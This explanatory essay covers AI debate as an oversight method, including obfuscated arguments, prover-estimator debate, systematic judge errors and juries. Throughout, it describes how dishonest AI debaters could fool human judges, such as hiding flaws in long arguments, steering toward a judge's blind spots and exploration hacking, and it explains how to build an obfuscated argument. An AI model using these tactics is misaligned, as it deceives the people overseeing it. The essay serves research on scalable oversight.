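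Instructions that keep a debate orderly can also remove dishonest tactics. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a broad position, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They worried that debaters trained to be truthful would otherwise use ambiguous wording until both were saying much the same thing. This is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but a dishonest debater might also choose to use ambiguous wording.

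The choice of questions may keep some dishonest arguments out of the transcripts. Experimenters need questions with known answers, and these often have a short, decisive piece of evidence, such as a sentence in a story or an input that makes a program fail. An honest debater who finds it can usually end the dispute. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that protocols may do well only where correct answers are available. The questions that debate is meant for may have evidence spread over hundreds of steps.

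### A flaw that nobody can find

The best-known failure of this kind came from Barnes and Christiano (2020). *Debate update* tested debate with human debaters and judges, and studied a set of physics problems in particular. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters were evasive, so the new rules made them state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Some debaters used a word ambiguously and later picked the more convenient meaning, so the new rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which wouldn't know what part of the argument was now in dispute.

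One tactic remained, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument. The debater gives a long argument with a few flawed steps, and neither side knows where the flaws are.

Suppose a proposer says that a bridge design is safe because each of its 100 joints will hold. The critic has seen many similar designs and is sure that this one will fail, but can't say which joint is at fault or explain the intuition to a judge. The judge has time to check one joint. If exactly one is faulty, a random check finds it 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, the judge sees that the joint passes and that the critic can't support the accusation.

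A lying critic can make the same accusation against a sound design, and the judge sees the same thing. A judge who sides with the proposer unless the check finds a fault will approve 99% of the faulty designs, while one who sides with the critic will reject every sound design.

Being nearly sure of each step doesn't help much either. If the bridge has 100 independent joints and the judge is 99% sure of each, the chance that they all hold is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To be 90% sure of the bridge, the judge would need to be about 99.9% sure of every joint.

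Barnes and Christiano had the same difficulty with honest arguments about physics. They wrote out less than half of each of two arguments and already had around 30 claims in each. On the claims at the bottom, which a judge would assess directly, the two sides disagreed most when one gave a probability of about 100% and the other gave 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

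They also describe how to construct an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. When the answer is wrong, the flaw is in the claim if the claim is false, and in the step from the claim to the answer if the claim is true. The opponent knows only that there is a flaw in one of these two places. Repeating this for each part doubles the number of places to look, so after seven rounds there are 128.

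In the earlier example, a debater falsely calls a huge number prime. This is an obfuscated argument, but Barnes and Christiano don't expect it to cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find, so failing to name one proves little. Honest debaters had no such reply to the physics arguments, which the researchers could construct for every physics problem they had been studying. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some of these arguments may be weaker than they seemed.

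None of this contradicts the theorem by Irving and colleagues, which covers debaters with unlimited computation, who would find the flaw. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be either short enough for such checks to work or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong.

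A static test in the usual format would rarely include an obfuscated argument. The judge reads the whole transcript, which is at most 900 words long, so there is little room for an argument too long to check. Researchers could add such arguments deliberately, since the physics problems had known answers, but they would need a format in which the judge sees only part of the argument.

### How prover-estimator debate responds

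One remedy is to make debaters write out every step of an argument so that none is hidden from the judge, as an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, does. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that people can check may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the shortcut and changes who has to find the flaw, since the prover must show where the estimator's probabilities are wrong. In the bridge example, the estimator can give every joint a 99% chance of holding. Suppose the prover bets that this is too low for some joint. If the joint is sound, the prover gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and if it is faulty, the prover loses 0.99. A prover who doesn't know where the fault is will pick the faulty joint 1% of the time, so its average gain is

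$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

The estimator can give each of the 100 joints a 99% chance of being sound and still predict that the bridge will almost certainly fail, because one faulty joint among 100 is consistent with those estimates. The prover also receives a lower reward when the estimator assigns its original answer a low probability, so it no longer benefits from obfuscation.

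To stop the estimator from dismissing everything, the protocol lets the prover bet on inconsistencies between the probability of a claim and the probabilities of its parts. The stakes rise each round, and a person judges the final claim. An honest prover should therefore eventually win back more than it lost in earlier rounds.

An honest prover can still lose with some arguments. If all 100 joints are sound, the estimator can give the same probabilities as before, and the prover gains only 0.01 by proving it wrong about a joint. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$. In the bridge argument, a 1% chance of being wrong about each joint can make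 the conclusion certain to change, so $\rho$ is 100.

The paper contrasts this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 400 of 600 studies do. A hundred of them would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the estimator would have to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong. $\rho$ is then 4, and would still be 4 with 6,000 studies. An honest prover has plenty to gain when an estimate is that far from the truth.

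Even with a stable argument, the honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth to which the prover breaks the argument down. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, this is 1/256, so the reward for honesty could be very small.

Several other things must be true for training to work:

- The prover knows the correct answer to every smaller claim in its argument.
- People judge the final claims correctly.
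- Each claim has only a few parts, because the estimator's computation grows exponentially with their number. Ten parts already have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator responds almost as well as it can.

The protocol is designed to reject an argument if it is unstable or the prover doesn't know the answers. A user would then lose a correct answer but wouldn't receive a wrong one. The other conditions matter for safety as well.

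The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of constructing one uses the correct answers at every step, so developers could not use it on the questions debate is meant for. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an empirical question, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained barely changed. The main theorem in the 2025 version also depended on a faulty definition of stability, which three additional authors corrected in 2026.

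### Mistakes that debaters can predict

So far, we have assumed that the judge is right about every step it checks. Real judges make mistakes, which UK AISI divides into random and systematic errors.

Two judges can both score 80% on a fixed test even if one has an 80% chance of being right on every question and the other is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Asking each question 11 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the first judge's accuracy to about 99%, as long as its mistakes are independent, but wouldn't change the second judge's. Debaters trained against the first judge would still win more often by arguing for the true answer, but those trained against the second could learn to steer each dispute towards the questions it gets wrong.

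One reason to collect repeated verdicts on the same transcripts is that they would distinguish these two judges. They wouldn't show whether debaters could steer a dispute toward the second judge's weak points.

In an online comment, Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for debate, notes that systematic bias can cause a failure before any training. If people are biased about the basic questions, even judging every branch of an argument in full could give the wrong answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that when AI agents do safety research, optimization would concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

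To deal with this, UK AISI proposes letting the critic overrule a small share of human answers, but that could make many true claims impossible to defend. One reader pointed out that the answers relevant to a particular question may be a tiny fraction of all human answers. A critic allowed to overrule 1% of all answers could therefore overrule every answer on one narrow topic, leaving an honest proposer with nothing to rely on. As in prover-estimator debate, protecting the judge means giving up some correct arguments that depend on only a few facts.

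It is also unclear how large the share should be, since nobody can measure human error on questions without known answers. Replies to the post suggest having teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and comparing their answers. Another suggestion is to raise the share until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, but that bases the share on keeping the system useful rather than on safety.

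### When a jury helps

Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about work at UK AISI, proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Juries, like panels of models, work best if their members make different mistakes. If the jurors share a bias, voting can make the result worse.

The table shows how both effects can occur. It assumes that an argument for a wrong answer fools a given share of people and that each juror responds to it independently.

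| Share of people fooled | One judge is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99% |
| 30% | 70% | 92% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 25% |

A jury protects well against tricks that work on a minority of people, but it is easier to fool than a single judge with tricks that work on most people. Debaters trained against a jury would have a strong incentive to look for arguments that fool the majority. Good average performance is therefore not enough, because the jury must also resist the most misleading argument the debaters can find. Carro and colleagues say that Voudouris and co-authors consider this robustness crucial, and that their own experiments measured only average performance.

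A diverse jury is harder to fool. Suppose an argument fools 90% of engineers but only 15% of doctors and 15% of lawyers. A jury of 11 engineers would almost never reach the right verdict. A jury of 11 people drawn at random from a population with equal numbers of each profession would be right about three-quarters of the time, because the argument would fool only 40% of that population. An argument that fools most people in all three professions would still usually succeed.

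It is hard to know in advance which judges will make different errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models as judges, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. The researchers suggest that a jury with more varied errors might gain more, but choosing one would require knowing which questions each model gets wrong. Carro and colleagues' experiment gives some support for using varied models, since discussion improved panels of seven varied models but not panels of similar ones.

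Better ways of combining verdicts can help when only some jurors fail. *RoPoLL* proves that a single faulty juror can distort an ordinary average of scores without limit, and proposes an alternative that tolerates faults in up to half the jury. That tolerance does not extend to a bias that most jurors share.

### What a safety argument needs besides accurate verdicts

The table lists the requirements of Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety argument and what researchers could learn about each from a fixed set of transcripts. It includes obfuscated arguments, which Elasky and colleagues list among the sketch's assumptions, and systematic human error, which UK AISI considers one of the sketch's weak points.

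| Requirement | What fixed transcripts can show |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts are accurate | Accuracy with the debaters and questions in the test |
| Debaters can't exploit systematic errors | Some of the errors, if researchers look for them |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | How the judge handles examples that researchers add deliberately |
| Training explores enough strategies | Almost nothing |
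| Training has converged | Almost nothing, unless the transcripts come from several stages of training |
| The error rate stays low in use | Something, if the model and questions match those in use |
| Occasional errors cause no unacceptable harm | Nothing, because this depends on what the model is allowed to do |

Exploration is perhaps the hardest requirement to check. If a model never tries a winning argument, by chance or through exploration hacking, the transcripts look the same as if no such argument existed. According to *Can we trust the judge?*, an essay on modelling human judges, Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater against a fixed opponent to search for flaws a human judge might miss. Researchers could add the arguments it finds to a static test, which would then include arguments the original debaters would not have produced.

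### Searching for the judge's mistakes

A fixed set of transcripts can be a useful test of a finished model even if it omits some dishonest arguments, just as a crash test is useful although it covers few of the ways a car can crash. The comparison is less convincing for training, because omitting a kind of crash from a test doesn't make a car more likely to crash that way, whereas training favours whatever arguments win, including any that the transcripts omit.

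Researchers can search for the judge's mistakes too. Liu and colleagues began with published lists of biases and kept those that appeared in at least two sources. They dropped any that were hard to trigger through text alone, then wrote arguments to exploit the remaining four. With human judges, the four techniques had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, though each estimate is very uncertain.

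A search like this can find a tactic that would appear in only 1 of every 10,000 ordinary transcripts. But it covers only tactics that the researchers think of and their models can write. Liu and colleagues dropped confirmation bias, for example, although Recchia and colleagues had found signs of it in people who were checking a model's answers. Liu and colleagues also used language models to screen their arguments, which may have removed some that would have fooled only people. And a list of known human weaknesses may be a poor guide to what AI systems will do, since *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that they will make errors that don't resemble human ones.

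Training debaters to win is a stronger way to search for weaknesses, because it doesn't depend on a list. Researchers can see which questions the trained debaters steer people towards and pay experts to answer a sample of them carefully. If the judge is wrong about many of these questions, the protocol has a serious problem. If the judge does well, this shows only that debaters of this ability, after this much training, didn't find a weakness.

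Researchers also have to search again after they fix a weakness, because the debaters can move on to another. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for evasion, ambiguity and several other tactics before they reached one they couldn't stop.
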